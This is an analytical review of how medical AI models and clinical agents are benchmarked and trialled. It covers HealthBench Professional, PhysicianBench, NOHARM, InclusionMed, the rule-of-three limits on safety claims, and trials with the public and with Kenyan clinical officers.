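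The task puts the physicians at a disadvantage. Doctors examine patients, talk to them and write short notes for colleagues who share their training. Unlike chatbots, they rarely write self-contained replies to typed questions. As with the doctors' answers in *ClinConsensus*, the physicians' replies may leave out things they knew. According to *Position*, 150 of the test's 1,135 criteria concern non-medical matters such as formatting or asking for more context. Hicks and colleagues' scoring procedure adjusts for the length of replies, which reduces the reward for writing more, but it can't credit doctors for knowledge they didn't write down.

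The grader may also favour the models. It is GPT-5.4, the model inside the product that came first, and a model may give higher scores to answers written in its own style, an advantage that physicians' replies don't have.

Nobody has measured these effects, so their combined direction is unknown. A gap of 15 points is too large to be luck, and it suggests that the product is better than physicians at writing this kind of reply, though not necessarily at looking after patients. OpenAI could test how much the format matters by telling half of the physicians, before they write, what a complete reply should contain. If their scores rose sharply, the original gap was partly due to writing habits.

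### Tuning an agent to the test

Once a test is public, other developers can work on the weaknesses that lose them points. *Cura 1T* (2026) describes a medical model built from Kimi-K2.6, a general model that scored 50.3 on HealthBench Professional. Kimi-K2.6 lost points mostly for leaving out things that the rubrics required, so the developers trained their model on examples aimed at those omissions.

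The first attempt raised the score to 60.1. But some answers got worse, losing 25 points on average, so the developers discarded that version. After they cleaned up the training examples and combined this work with training for other tests, the model reached 66.2, well above ChatGPT for Clinicians. An answer that no longer omits a warning is better for the patient. But the model may also have learned to mention whatever rubrics tend to reward, so a higher score on the same test isn't enough to show that its answers are better for patients.

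Cruz and Rey-Blanco's agent scored 62.7 without further training. It uses Google's general Gemini models, 14 medical tools and separate instructions for different specialties. This result weakens the case for specialised models, since a general one with good tools scored slightly above OpenAI's clinical product. The 3.7-point lead is small compared with the 2.3-point standard error on the agent's score, and Cruz and Rey-Blanco don't treat it as decisive.

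They also developed the agent on the test itself. They chose which three specialties should get their own instructions by looking at where earlier versions had lost points on the 525 examples. The agent's built-in list of dangerous combinations includes loperamide with fever, which is the problem in the request for translated patient instructions. The rule is sensible, but developers who had never seen the test might not have included it. Tuning the agent on half of the examples and reporting its score on the other half would give a fairer estimate.

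Non-medical details of how the test was run changed the score by more than the agent's lead. The test is commonly run by passing on only the user's last message. If the user asks about a diet and then writes "now give me a table", the agent receives only the request for a table. Passing on the whole conversation raised the agent's score by 5.0 or 6.3 points, depending on the grader. Only 115 of the 525 examples have a follow-up message, so the gain on those must have averaged more than 20 points. OpenAI has not said which method it used for its own product. Replacing GPT-5.4 with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the grader raised the final version's score from 62.7 to 65.9. Gemini may give higher scores in general, or it may favour an agent built on Gemini. Grading a rival's answers with both models would show which.

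### Which doctors?

A claim to outperform doctors also depends on who the doctors were. *Towards Autonomous Medical Artificial Intelligence Agents*, which *Nature* published in 2026 with the referees' reports, tested an agent called MIRA in a simulated record system. MIRA, which ran on the older OpenAI model GPT-4o, questioned a simulated patient, ordered tests, made a diagnosis and planned treatment. The 574 cases covered eight diseases and came from MIMIC-IV, a public database of real hospital records. Six physicians worked through 311 of the same cases.

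The submitted paper stated that the agent significantly outperformed the six physicians. Four were residents, doctors still in specialist training, and two were specialists. The cases were emergencies, but none of the six was a board-certified emergency physician. The referees objected that this group could not support a claim about physicians in general, and one asked for a new comparison with board-certified emergency physicians.

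The authors replied that Germany has no formal board certification in emergency medicine and that residents do most of the daily work in its emergency departments, but they added four board-certified physicians with 7 to 11 years of experience and repeated the evaluation. Residents are a reasonable comparison for estimating what would happen in a German emergency department without the agent, but a poor one for judging how the agent compares with the best care available.

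The published claim is more cautious. According to the summary in pharmaphorum's *AI agents can beat doctors in clinical decision-making*, MIRA's diagnoses were about as accurate as those of both groups of physicians, and more accurate for some diseases, notably pancreatitis.

Another objection concerned the scoring of a task in which the agent and the doctors had to prescribe the medicines that patients were already taking at home. The agent matched 94.6% of them and the doctors 5.1%. Several doctors had written "continue home medications", a normal instruction in a hospital, but the scoring rule counted it as no match. After the authors gave it full credit, the board-certified group differed from the hospital's records in 11.5% of decisions. The agent still scored higher, but most of the original gap seems to have come from the rule. A referee pointed out that some of the remaining differences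 may be equally good choices, because the hospital's own decision was the only reference answer.

The referees also noticed that the agent ordered 51.1% of the available blood tests, while the original six physicians ordered 34.6%. A doctor who ordered more tests might also have made more correct diagnoses. The authors replied that the extra orders were for blood tests, which do little harm, and not for scans. That addresses most of the safety concern, but the agent and the physicians still had different amounts of information for their diagnoses.

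GPT-4o may have seen the MIMIC-IV records, which date from 2008 to 2019, in training, and this contamination could have helped only the agent. The paper lists this among its limitations, where it was added at a referee's request. The simulated patients probably helped the agent as well. The software based them on summaries written after the hospital stay, so they described their illness more clearly than a frightened person in an emergency department would. Getting a clear story from a confused patient is part of a doctor's skill, and this test gave the doctors little chance to use it.

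### Independent reproduction

Most of these comparisons come from people who built one of the systems involved. In *InclusionMed*, released in November 2026, outsiders tried to rerun medical tests under common conditions. The team cut 388 candidate tests to eight after an audit, based partly on whether published scores still separated the models. They then ran eight general models on all eight tests.

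Four tests failed at this last stage. Three of them mostly measure medical knowledge, and the best three models all scored at least 85% on each, so there was little room to tell strong models apart. The fourth was the original HealthBench, where the models' scores had a standard deviation of 4 points or less. The four tests that passed were HealthBench Professional, PhysicianBench, 22 computing tasks from medical research, and CHI-Bench, which covers administrative work such as insurance approvals.

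The rule that excluded HealthBench does not account for the size of the test. HealthBench has 5,000 conversations, so a model's average score has a standard error of well under a point, and a gap of 2 or 3 points can be real. PhysicianBench has only 100 tasks. Liu and colleagues' results imply that inconsistency alone would make equally good agents differ with a standard deviation of about 3.4 points after one run each. A small test can therefore come close to passing the rule because of noise, while a large test can fail it despite separating the models reliably.

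The team added a private test of its own and ranked 22 models on all five. Its "reasoning" score averages HealthBench Professional and the private test, and its "agency" score averages the other three. The five models with the highest overall scores were:

| Model | Overall | Reasoning | Agency | PhysicianBench alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.1 | 54.2 | 45.7 | 59 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 48.9 | 55.4 | 44.7 | 61 |
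| Claude Fable 5.1 | 48.9 | 53.3 | 46.1 | 62 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 45.1 | 58.7 | 36.1 | 46 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 44.5 | 58.3 | 35.4 | 40 |

The first three are too close to rank, but results differ greatly between reasoning and agency. OpenAI's two models lead in reasoning but trail the other three by about 10 points in agency. A smaller OpenAI model, GPT-6 Luna, came eighth in reasoning and twentieth in agency. A hospital that chose a model by its written answers could easily pick one that is weak at working in patient records.

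The graders may explain part of this pattern. OpenAI built one of the two reasoning tests, and its models graded both. GPT-6.1 Sol graded the private test and also took it. On two of the agency tests, OpenAI's models ran in its own Codex software, while most others ran in Anthropic's Claude Code. This difference in software can't explain the PhysicianBench results, because every model used the same software there and GPT-6 Astra still finished 16 points behind Claude Fable 5.1. Regrading the reasoning tests with another company's model would show how much of OpenAI's lead depends on the grader.

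Rankings by role are less reliable than those by capability. GLM-5.3 came fourteenth for work done by healthcare professionals and fourth for administrative work, but the administrative ranking depends on CHI-Bench alone, where only three successful runs out of 225 separated it from first place. None of the five tests is mainly about helping patients directly, so the index has no ranking for that role.

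Cost can also decide the choice between models. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5 have the same overall score, but an average task cost $4.12 with Fable and $1.68 with Opus. People often argue for small specialised agents like QuarkMedSearch on price, because they should be much cheaper to run than a model with hundreds of billions of parameters. The index can't yet be used to test this, because all 22 of its models are general.

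## From a test score to a claim of safety

An agent is clinically safe for a given use if it seldom harms patients in that use and any harm it does is rarely serious. A claim of safety has to specify the use because a specialist can correct a drafted plan before anyone acts on it, but nobody corrects an order that an agent places alone. *Evaluating Medical LLMs by Levels of Autonomy* (2025) therefore treats evaluation as a way to show that a system is good enough for one defined purpose, with a stated amount of freedom to act.

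An agent can have a high average score and still give a dangerous answer. Suppose it gives excellent advice to 99 patients and recommends a lethal dose to the hundredth. If the lethal answer scores zero, the average falls by only one point out of 100. A single run of PhysicianBench has a standard error of about five points, so it could not reliably detect that drop.

Companies have an obvious interest in presenting a good score as a sign of safety. In AMBOSS's *AI Mode*, the medical reference company advertises its product as number one in the "NOHARM Safety Benchmark", a test of harmful advice that covered 31 AI systems. First place shows that the other 30 did no better, which is compatible with all 31 being dangerous. Anyone who concludes from a high score on an expert-verified test that an agent is safe to use is relying on four premises:

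- the tasks in the test resemble the intended use;
- the score falls when advice is harmful, not only when it is incomplete;
- rare, severe errors would show up in a test of that size;
- the agent does as well with real doctors and patients as it did in the test.

### How close the tasks are to the work

PhysicianBench does well here because its tasks come from questions that doctors actually sent to specialists. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht et al., 2025) uses the same kind of Stanford consultation. A hospital that wants an agent to draft replies to such questions for a specialist to review could reasonably accept the premise for either test.

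The inference from a test score to safety weakens quickly as the use changes. Wu and colleagues note that their cases are mostly puzzling, non-urgent problems from outpatient clinics, so the results may not apply to hospital wards or to simple visits. The cases are also tidier than the originals, because specialists made small changes to the recommendations or added missing details in 61% of them.

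Other uses have hardly any tests. *InclusionMed* could identify a country for 338 of the 1,034 tasks in its five test sets, and 318 of those were set in the United States. Of its 388 candidate test sets, only 79 involved more than one round of interaction. An agent that talks to patients needs this kind of test, because patients don't arrive with a complete summary. *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026) objects that existing tests measure performance on selected patients rather than on someone who walks in "frightened, and only half able to say what is wrong".

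### Different harm, same score

In PhysicianBench's adrenal case, the agent misidentified the form of the disease, proposed an unsuitable drug, daily fludrocortisone, and never ordered the cardiology referral it had named. The log that Liu and colleagues published shows that the patient's blood pressure had reached 164/86, her pulse was between 105 and 127, and she was already taking a blood pressure medicine. Fludrocortisone could have raised her blood pressure further. The agent had also retrieved her level of aldosterone, the hormone the drug replaces, and it was not low.

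The plan included an antibody test that might have exposed the mistake, since it checks for the autoimmune damage the agent had assumed. But in its summary, the agent called the drug "essential" and did not suggest waiting for the result.

Under PhysicianBench's all-or-nothing rule, a second run whose only error was leaving out a repeat thyroid test could also score zero. A doctor would fix that plan in a few seconds, but following the first run's plan could put the patient in hospital.

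Omissions can be harmful. People with adrenal insufficiency need more hydrocortisone when they fall ill, and without it they can die. The agent's plan included the instruction to raise the dose during illness. A third run that left out this instruction but made no other mistake might be the most dangerous of the three, and it would also score zero.

Rubrics with points can distinguish these cases if someone has anticipated the dangerous answer. *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions* (2025) points out that HealthBench penalises unsafe advice only if a clinician listed that particular advice as unsafe. There are countless ways to give bad advice, so most go unpenalised. General criteria such as "recommends nothing unsafe" cover more, but the grader has to recognise the danger by itself.

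Large penalties are of limited help. Gumus's test of evidence searches deducts points for faults such as invented citations, but no answer can score below zero. Once an answer reaches zero, another dangerous statement doesn't lower its score, and it scores the same as a blank answer.

Separate scores for safety can reveal differences that an overall score hides. *InclusionMed* divided the HealthBench Professional results of its ten best models by the kind of expertise each request needed. Gemini 4 Argon and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored almost the same on medical understanding, at 60.4 and 59.5, but scored 51.0 and 21.0 on safety and ethics. The ten models ranged from 21.0 to 62.5 in that category, the widest spread of the six categories. These scores are average marks for answers on a subject, so they don't show how many answers would have hurt someone.

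### Tests that grade harm directly

Such counts are uncommon. Fan and colleagues found that studies of medical agents assess safety less consistently than task performance. NOHARM is the most thorough attempt to make harm the main measure.

Wu and colleagues began with 100 consultations in ten specialties. They used eight language models to generate both sensible and harmful actions a doctor might take in each consultation, then merged the 17,278 suggestions into 4,249 distinct actions. Three board-certified physicians, at least two of them specialists, independently rated each action from 1 to 9. Leaving out an action rated 7 or above is an *error of omission*, and recommending one rated 3 or below is an *error of commission*. Either error counts as severe only if all three physicians judged it so. In the combined score, a severe error counts as much as three moderate errors or 24 mild ones.

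In one case, a 68-year-old woman with advanced melanoma had a serious reaction five days after an infusion of the cancer drug nivolumab, with a rash, violent shivering and unstable blood pressure. She wants to continue, and her next dose is due in two weeks. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 advised withholding the dose, involving her oncologist and referring her urgently to an allergy specialist. Google's older Gemini 2.5 Pro advised going ahead more slowly, with preventive medicines and close monitoring. Its plan is detailed and considerate, and a grader who rewarded thoroughness might well rate it highly.

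The study's current version covers 20 language models and four clinical products that search medical sources. Depending on the system, between 2.9% and 24.6% of cases contained at least one severe error. Omissions made up more than 80% of the severe errors. For comparison, Wu and colleagues included a plan of doing nothing, which would have been severely harmful in 37% of cases.

These percentages are not rates of injury. Wu and colleagues describe their automatic grader as very strict, because it often counts an action as missing when the answer only implies it. This raises the percentages, while requiring three physicians to agree on "severe" lowers them. The grader can also only match advice to actions on its list. It would miss a dangerous suggestion that none of the eight models had made, so the real share of commission errors may be higher than reported. The grading itself looks sound,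 since the grader agreed with physicians on individual actions (kappa 0.80) about as well as the physicians agreed with one another (0.78).

*A Novel Evaluation Benchmark for Medical LLMs* (2025) reports safety and effectiveness separately. Thirty-two specialists wrote and reviewed 2,069 open questions from 26 hospital departments, with criteria weighted by the consequences of getting them wrong. Six models averaged 62.3% for effectiveness and 54.7% for safety, and their performance dropped by 13.3% in high-risk situations. The models are old by now, but the drop is a more lasting finding than their scores because an average over ordinary questions would overstate how well a model handles dangerous ones.

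*No-Harm-Jury* (Puertas Gallardo and Ceresa, 2026) used a jury of five language models instead of clinicians to grade a small model's answers to existing medical questions. Each juror scored every answer from 0 to 1 on seven kinds of harm, including misinformation, loss of privacy and unnecessary expense. An answer counted as critical if the median score for any kind of harm reached 0.4. The jury flagged 13.4% of the answers to MedQA questions but only 2.9% of those to PubMedQA, a set of questions about research papers.

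The 13.4% is hard to interpret. Misinformation triggered most of the verdicts, so the jury may largely have been detecting wrong exam answers. No patient in a MedQA question receives treatment, so the jurors had to predict what would have followed. One of the five jurors was the model that wrote the answers. Without clinicians' verdicts on the same answers, the method is better suited to finding answers for a doctor to read than to estimating a rate of harm.

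### The best case for a high score

The strongest support for inferring safety from a test score also comes from NOHARM. Wu and colleagues compared models' NOHARM results with their scores on other tests of medical knowledge and general ability. Across all the models, scores on the typical other test accounted for 53% of the variation in severe errors. Models that know more medicine make fewer dangerous mistakes, so a score that measures only knowledge is still some evidence of safety.

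Among the better half of the models, the figure fell to 9%. Part of this fall is a statistical effect, because good models differ little from one another and, with only 100 underlying cases, much of that difference is due to chance. The low figure therefore doesn't prove that knowledge stops mattering. But a hospital chooses among the good models, and the other tests would have been almost no help in identifying which of them makes fewer severe errors.

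A defender of the inference can also compare the agent with the care it would replace. Many patients wait a long time for a specialist, and waiting can hurt them. Wu and colleagues had 101 generalist physicians each write plans for six of the cases, including two without AI. Access to AI improved the physicians' scores, but the leading models scored even higher on their own. If the alternative to an imperfect agent is an unaided generalist, refusing to use the agent could cause more harm than using it.

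This is a serious argument, but it depends on written plans, and many of the omissions concerned counselling and follow-up, which a doctor might handle in conversation without writing them down. Comparing the AI with doing nothing is even weaker, because a doctor without AI still treats the patient. The results support the claim that a good model writes a more complete plan than a busy generalist, which is a reason to try it under supervision. An agent working alone would need to meet a higher standard, including a low rate of the rare errors that a small test can't detect.

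### What a clean record rules out

Suppose an agent commits a harmful act in a share *p* of tasks, and the tasks are independent. The chance that it completes *n* tasks without any harmful act is

(1 − p)ⁿ

If the true rate is 3%, the chance of 100 clean tasks is 0.97¹⁰⁰, or just under 5%. Any lower rate makes a clean record more likely, so statisticians treat 3% as roughly the highest rate consistent with 100 clean tasks. For *n* clean tasks the limit is about 3/*n*, which gives the *rule of three* its name. The table also shows the cost of reviewing new tasks at PhysicianBench's minimum of 40 minutes each and $200 an hour.

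| Tasks without a harmful act | Highest rate still plausible | Clinicians' review time | Cost of review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 67 hours | $13,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 667 hours | $133,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 2,000 hours | $400,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 20,000 hours | $4 million |

An agent with a perfect safety record on PhysicianBench's 100 tasks could therefore still commit 3,000 harmful acts in every 100,000 uses. Ruling out a rate above 1 in 1,000 would take about 3,000 tasks without a harmful act. The uncertainty is greater for a single specialty. PhysicianBench has ten tasks in endocrinology, the field of the adrenal case, and ten tasks without a harmful act can't rule out a rate of 25%.

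Running the same tasks again adds little, and variations on a case have the same weakness. NOHARM has 1,100 items, but they consist of 100 cases and ten altered versions of each. Wu and colleagues report that the correlation between results on versions of the same case is between 0.5 and 0.85. The equivalent number of independent cases is

1,100 / (1 + 10 × correlation)

or between 116 and 183. Even a system without a single severe error in all 1,100 items could have a true rate of around 2%.

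The rule also assumes that the grader catches every harmful act. If it catches only 70% of them, ruling out a harm rate of 1 in 1,000 takes nearly 4,300 clean tasks instead of 3,000. The grader may also flag safe answers by mistake. If it flags 1% of them, clinicians would have to review about 30 false alarms in 3,000 tasks before anyone could call the record clean.

One good reply to this pessimism is that developers often choose difficult cases, where an agent should make more mistakes than in everyday work. Making no mistakes on these cases is therefore stronger evidence of safety than the rule suggests.

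The other is that testers can concentrate on the patients most at risk. Suppose nearly all the serious harm would occur in one patient in 50, such as those taking a drug that interacts badly with many others. An overall rate of 1 in 1,000 then means a rate of about 1 in 20 among these patients, and 60 cases without serious harm are enough to rule that out. This cuts the number of cases needed by a factor of 50, but only if the testers know which patients are at risk. Few people would have included patients using steroid eye drops before reading the adrenal case.

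### Between the answer and the patient

Unless an agent acts alone, its answer affects no one until a person uses it. Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions*, tried to measure how much performance is lost at that step. They reanalysed a trial by Bean and colleagues in which members of the public used chatbots to work out what was wrong in a medical scenario. The models named the right condition 95% of the time when given a complete, doctor-written description, while participants using the models named it 34% of the time.

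Raman and colleagues removed the test's advantages one at a time:

| Situation | Correct condition | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Complete description written by a doctor | 95% | |
| Single message written by a user | 83% | 12 points |
| Conversation over several messages | 64% | 19 points |
| The user's own final answer | 34% | 30 points |

The first 31 points come from differences in the conversation, which a better test could include. The last 30 depend on what people do with the advice, so no set of questions for a model can measure them. The division is approximate, because removing the advantages in another order would change the first two losses, and the last loss is what was left over. A doctor would probably lose fewer points than a member of the public. Still, the result gives a rough idea of how much of the gap even a realistic test of the model alone could close.

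Human review can also make an agent safer in use than it was on the test. The adrenal patient's specialist had notes going back to her 2019 diagnosis, so would have had a good chance of rejecting the drug. Wu and colleagues make a similar point about omissions, which do the most damage if a doctor treats the model's answer as complete.

But people check less carefully when a system is usually right. In an invented example, one agent makes a dangerous mistake in 5% of cases and doctors miss 30% of those mistakes, so 1.5% of patients are affected. A better agent makes half as many mistakes, but doctors trust it more and miss 70% of them, so 1.75% of patients are affected, even though the second agent would score higher on tests. Wu and colleagues warn of this effect but did not measure it. They did find the opposite failure, in which physicians left out good advice the AI had given them.

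### Testing the test

Researchers could check whether scores predict what happens with patients, instead of arguing about each premise. Alaa, Hartvigsen and colleagues (2025) borrow this idea from psychology in *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity*. Psychologists cannot measure depression directly, so they use questionnaires and then have to show that the answers reflect depression. A test's *construct validity* is the degree to which it measures what it is supposed to measure. Alaa and colleagues argue that clinical reasoning cannot be observed directly either.

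They describe several kinds of evidence. *Criterion validity* means that scores correlate with an outside result that matters. A depression questionnaire has it if psychiatrists tend to diagnose depression in people with high scores. *Content validity* means that the questions cover the whole subject. One review found that a widely used depression questionnaire fully covered six of the nine official criteria, partly covered two and left out agitation. The same check can be applied to PhysicianBench, which has ten tasks in haematology but only one in oncology, so its score is very little help to a cancer clinic.

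Medical tests can be checked against real cases more easily than tests in most fields because hospitals keep detailed records. Alaa and colleagues propose matching exam questions to real patients with the same condition, then seeing whether models that do well on the questions also diagnose the patients correctly. When they compared popular tests with clinical data, they found significant gaps. Researchers have done similar studies of exams for doctors, including one on the link between licensing scores and later professional success. That link may not hold for a language model, because doctors who pass have also spent years with patients, and a model can pass without having learned anything that experience teaches.

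The proposal has practical limits. The adrenal patient's diagnosis code reads "adrenal insufficiency, unspecified", so checking answers against codes would have marked either form of the disease as correct. The right form appeared only in the clinic notes. Records also show what doctors did, which may not have been best, and they can't show what would have happened under the agent's plan. They are therefore much better for validating a test of diagnosis than a test of treatment.

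Estimating the link between test scores and clinical results is also hard because it takes many models, and hospitals replace models within months. NOHARM showed that a link that holds across all models may almost vanish among the best. Test makers could still do far more than they do. The checklist for medical tests in *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2025) gives no points for ignoring the link to clinical performance, one for discussing it and two for preliminary evidence.

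### Why a poor score still counts

An unvalidated test can still be useful for ruling agents out, even when a pass is weak grounds for using one. Raman and colleagues call good test performance necessary but not sufficient. For example, suppose 20 of 100 agents are safe for a particular use, and 19 of those 20 pass a test, as do 40 of the 80 unsafe ones. An agent that passes has a 32% chance of being safe (19 of 59), compared with about 2% (1 of 41) for one that fails.

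As models improve, more unsafe agents pass, so a pass becomes even weaker evidence of safety. If 72 of the 80 unsafe agents pass, a passing agent has a 21% chance of being safe, almost the same as before the test. Passing MedQA now provides similarly little evidence that an agent is safe.

A poor score is a convincing reason to reject an agent only if the failures would matter in use. Some failures in MedAgentBench were only formatting errors. Physicians also did poorly on *ClinConsensus*, and their scores would not be grounds to ban them from practice. Someone should read a sample of an agent's failures before rejecting it.

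In the adrenal run, an agent that had the patient's diagnosis in front of it confidently recommended the wrong drug. That one run is enough to prove that an agent can make this error, which no number of clean runs could rule out. A hospital that finds such a failure can also add a specific safeguard, such as requiring a specialist to approve any new hormone treatment. It couldn't tell from an average score which safeguard to add.

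### What regulators ask for

The US Food and Drug Administration's 2026 discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI proposes testing the device as deployed, "and not the foundation model standing alone", Gumus reports. A discussion paper invites comments and sets no binding requirement, so it does not establish what score, if any, the agency would accept as evidence of safety.

The proposal would nevertheless rule out the common shortcut of using a model's test result to judge a product built on it, since the two can score very differently. ChatGPT for Clinicians, for example, scored much higher than the model inside it. For an agent, the device includes the search engine, the instructions, the connection to the record system and the limits on what the agent may order. A developer who changed any of these would have reason to test again.

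In a public comment on the paper, Gumus recommended grading rules with penalties that developers set in advance, repeated runs, margins of error that account for related questions, and audits of the agent's tool calls. Wu and colleagues think that automated audits of harm could become a standard part of clearing new products. Both proposals would make test scores better evidence, but they would not show what doctors and patients do with the answers unless the test of the device "as deployed" includes the people who use it.

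## What studies of actual use have added

Several research groups have given AI systems to members of the public or to clinicians and recorded what happened. Most of these systems, such as chatbots or programs that comment on a clinician's notes, are simpler than the agents described so far. The results are still relevant to agents, because people must also decide what to do with an agent's advice, and an agent that talks to patients depends on what they tell it.

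### Members of the public with a chatbot

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) describes the Oxford-led trial that Raman and colleagues reanalysed. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios and agreed on the right course of action for each, on a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. In one scenario, a 20-year-old student gets a sudden, severe headache at the cinema. Four other doctors listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms in each scenario.

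The 1,298 participants, all UK adults, played the patient. They chose a course of action and named the conditions they had considered. The researchers randomly assigned them to use one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group, whose members could use whatever they normally would at home. Most of them relied on internet search or their own knowledge.

| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
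|---|---|---|
| Models given the full scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | Under 34.5% | About 43% |
| People without them | About 47% | About 43% |

The 47% is an estimate based on the published odds, which were 1.76 times as high in the control group. That group is the trial's most important addition to what a test set can show, because it allows researchers to measure whether a chatbot helps people. A chatbot that raised people's success rate from 20% to 34% would be useful, even though the model alone scored 95%. In this trial, people with a chatbot did no better than the control group at choosing what to do, and they did worse at naming the condition.

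The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and only 34% of the suggestions were correct. Participants then listed an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were correct, so they were hardly better than chance at picking out the correct suggestions. The researchers also read 30 of the conversations closely. In 16 of them, the user's first message left out necessary information, and the user added symptoms later in only seven of those.

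Two users described a brain haemorrhage in very similar words. One model reply advised seeking emergency care, while the other advised lying down in a dark room. A test set could catch such inconsistency by including several wordings of each question, but it could not show how people choose among the model's suggestions.

The models date from 2024, and newer ones may ask better questions. The participants were not ill and earned £2.25 for acting out a script. A person with a real headache might give more detail, or be too frightened to give any. The scenarios covered common conditions, which people can often manage without help, so a chatbot might be more useful for rare ones.

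### How much of a model's lead reaches doctors

Doctors should be better than the public at judging a model's suggestions. *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* (2026) summarises three randomised trials, two by Goh and colleagues and one by McDuff and colleagues, that scored doctors with and without AI, and the AI alone.

| Task | Doctors alone | Doctors with AI | AI alone | Share of the AI's lead that doctors gained |
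|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis, 6 cases (2024) | 74% | 76% | 92% | 11% |
| Managing a patient's care, 5 cases (2025) | 35.7% | 43.0% | 43.7% | 91% |
| Listing possible diagnoses, 302 cases (2025) | 44.4% | 51.7% | 59.1% | 50% |

A model's own score is a poor guide to how much doctors will gain from using it. In the first trial, doctors gained very little from a model that far outperformed them. In the second, doctors with AI did almost as well as the AI alone, as people who rely on test scores would hope. Each trial had only five or six cases, so the results are rough, but the difference between them is large enough to support this conclusion.

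All three trials used tidy written cases, and no patient received treatment as a result.

### A warning system in Kenyan clinics

Penda Health runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, where most patients see a clinical officer, a practitioner with a three-year diploma. Its AI Consult tool sends the officer's notes to GPT-4o and shows a green, yellow or red signal with advice. The first version, introduced in February 2024, gave feedback only on request, and officers used it in about 60% of visits. The 2025 version checks the notes automatically.

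*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom et al., 2025) covers about 40,000 visits. Clinicians with the AI tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it, iAfrica reports. These results from ordinary clinics are encouraging, although OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, was a partner in the study. Fewer errors don't necessarily mean healthier patients, because many people recover from a minor infection whatever the treatment.

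A later trial, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), measured patient outcomes. The researchers randomly assigned 52 clinical officers to work with the tool and 51 to work without it. Between April and July 2025, they enrolled 9,691 patients at 16 clinics and phoned them after three and 14 days. The main outcome was *treatment failure*, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing emergency care, or suffering harm such as a missed diagnosis. Two physicians who did not know which group a patient was in judged each reported event, and a third settled any disagreement.

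Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients in the AI group (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 in the control group (2.0%). But after the researchers adjusted for differences between clinics and between officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI. The margin of error runs from 45% lower to 8% higher, so the trial does not establish a benefit.

The raw and adjusted results probably point in opposite directions because the groups were unevenly spread across the clinics. One clinic had 1,088 patients in the AI group and 401 in the control group, while another had 90 and 585. If patients at the first clinic were more likely to have lasting symptoms for reasons unrelated to the tool, the raw figures would make the tool look worse than it was. The adjusted estimates favoured the tool at 14 of the 16 clinics, but the statistical method pulls each clinic's estimate towards the average, so the agreement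 between clinics is weaker evidence than it seems.

The trial was designed to detect a fall in failures from 2% to 1%. The adjusted estimate is a smaller benefit, about five fewer failures per 1,000 patients. By a standard calculation, a trial would need more than 30,000 patients to detect a benefit of that size reliably. Agweyu and colleagues report that detecting a modest effect on deaths and hospital admissions would take over 100,000 patients.

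#### Good advice, partly followed

The tool had clearer effects on the officers' records. Physicians who reviewed 2,000 visits rated the diagnoses, treatment plans and notes more highly when officers had used AI, with the odds of a better rating about 1.7 times as high. Part of this improvement may be in the writing, because officers could copy the tool's suggestions into the record without changing the treatment they gave.

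The physicians also reviewed 1,000 of the red alerts. They rated the advice as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate in 92% of cases, and as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree in 4%. But officers followed the advice completely in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The physicians considered the officers' decisions justified in 28.4% of cases.

A test set could have produced a figure like the 92%, because clinicians can grade advice without watching anyone use it, but it could not have predicted that officers would fully follow only one alert in five. Because they fully followed so few, a stronger model might not help as much as its scores suggest. OpenAI notes that its models' HealthBench scores doubled from GPT-4o to the later o3. A model like o3 might catch problems that GPT-4o missed, but where GPT-4o's warning was already sound, better advice would change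 little unless officers acted on it.

Michigan Public (2026) describes a case from after the trial in which an officer, Njeri, did act. She heard a whooshing sound in a baby's chest and referred the child to a specialist, who confirmed a heart defect. Njeri credits the tool and says she would have missed the problem on any other day. If she had sent the baby home, the mistake might easily have gone unnoticed for more than two weeks, so the trial's 14-day follow-up could miss some of the tool's most valuable effects, as well as some delayed harms.

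Seventeen patients in the control group and 14 in the AI group died or went to hospital, and reviewers did not attribute any of these events to the tool. Even with no such harm found among 4,693 patients, the true rate could plausibly be as high as about 1 in 1,600, by the rule of three. Agweyu and colleagues call the tool safe in their summary but warn that the trial was too small to rule out rare harms.

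Penda already audited its officers' work and gave them feedback, so there was less room for improvement than in many public clinics. A failure would have wasted little money, because the model cost about four US cents per patient, less than the savings on antibiotics.

### Physicians trying a product before release

A company can also ask doctors to use a product in their work before it goes on sale, as OpenAI did with ChatGPT for Clinicians. According to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Clinicians*, physician advisers tried it in 6,924 conversations across patient care, documentation and research, and rated 99.6% of the responses as safe and accurate.

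This kind of review has an advantage over most test sets because its questions come from doctors' daily work, so the tasks are examples of the intended use, at least for doctors like these advisers.

If each conversation had one rated response, the other 0.4% is about 28 responses. A doctor who asked ten questions a day would get one such response about every 25 days, and 10,000 such doctors would together get 400 a day. How much this matters depends on the faults, which could range from the wrong year for a guideline to a lethal dose. If all 28 were trivial, the rate of dangerous responses could still be as high as about 1 in 2,300 conversations, by the rule of three. If all 28 were dangerous, the rate would be 1 in 250.

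The true share of faulty responses could also be higher than 0.4%. Doctors often ask a question because they don't know the answer, so they may not notice a convincing mistake unless they look up the answer elsewhere. The true share would be about 0.6% if they caught 70% of the faulty responses, and about 1.3% if they caught 30%.

Omissions are probably a bigger problem, because they are hard to notice in a finished response and made up most of the errors that Wu and colleagues found. This may help explain why the same product scored 59.0 on HealthBench Professional, which over-represents hard requests and uses rubrics that penalise omissions.

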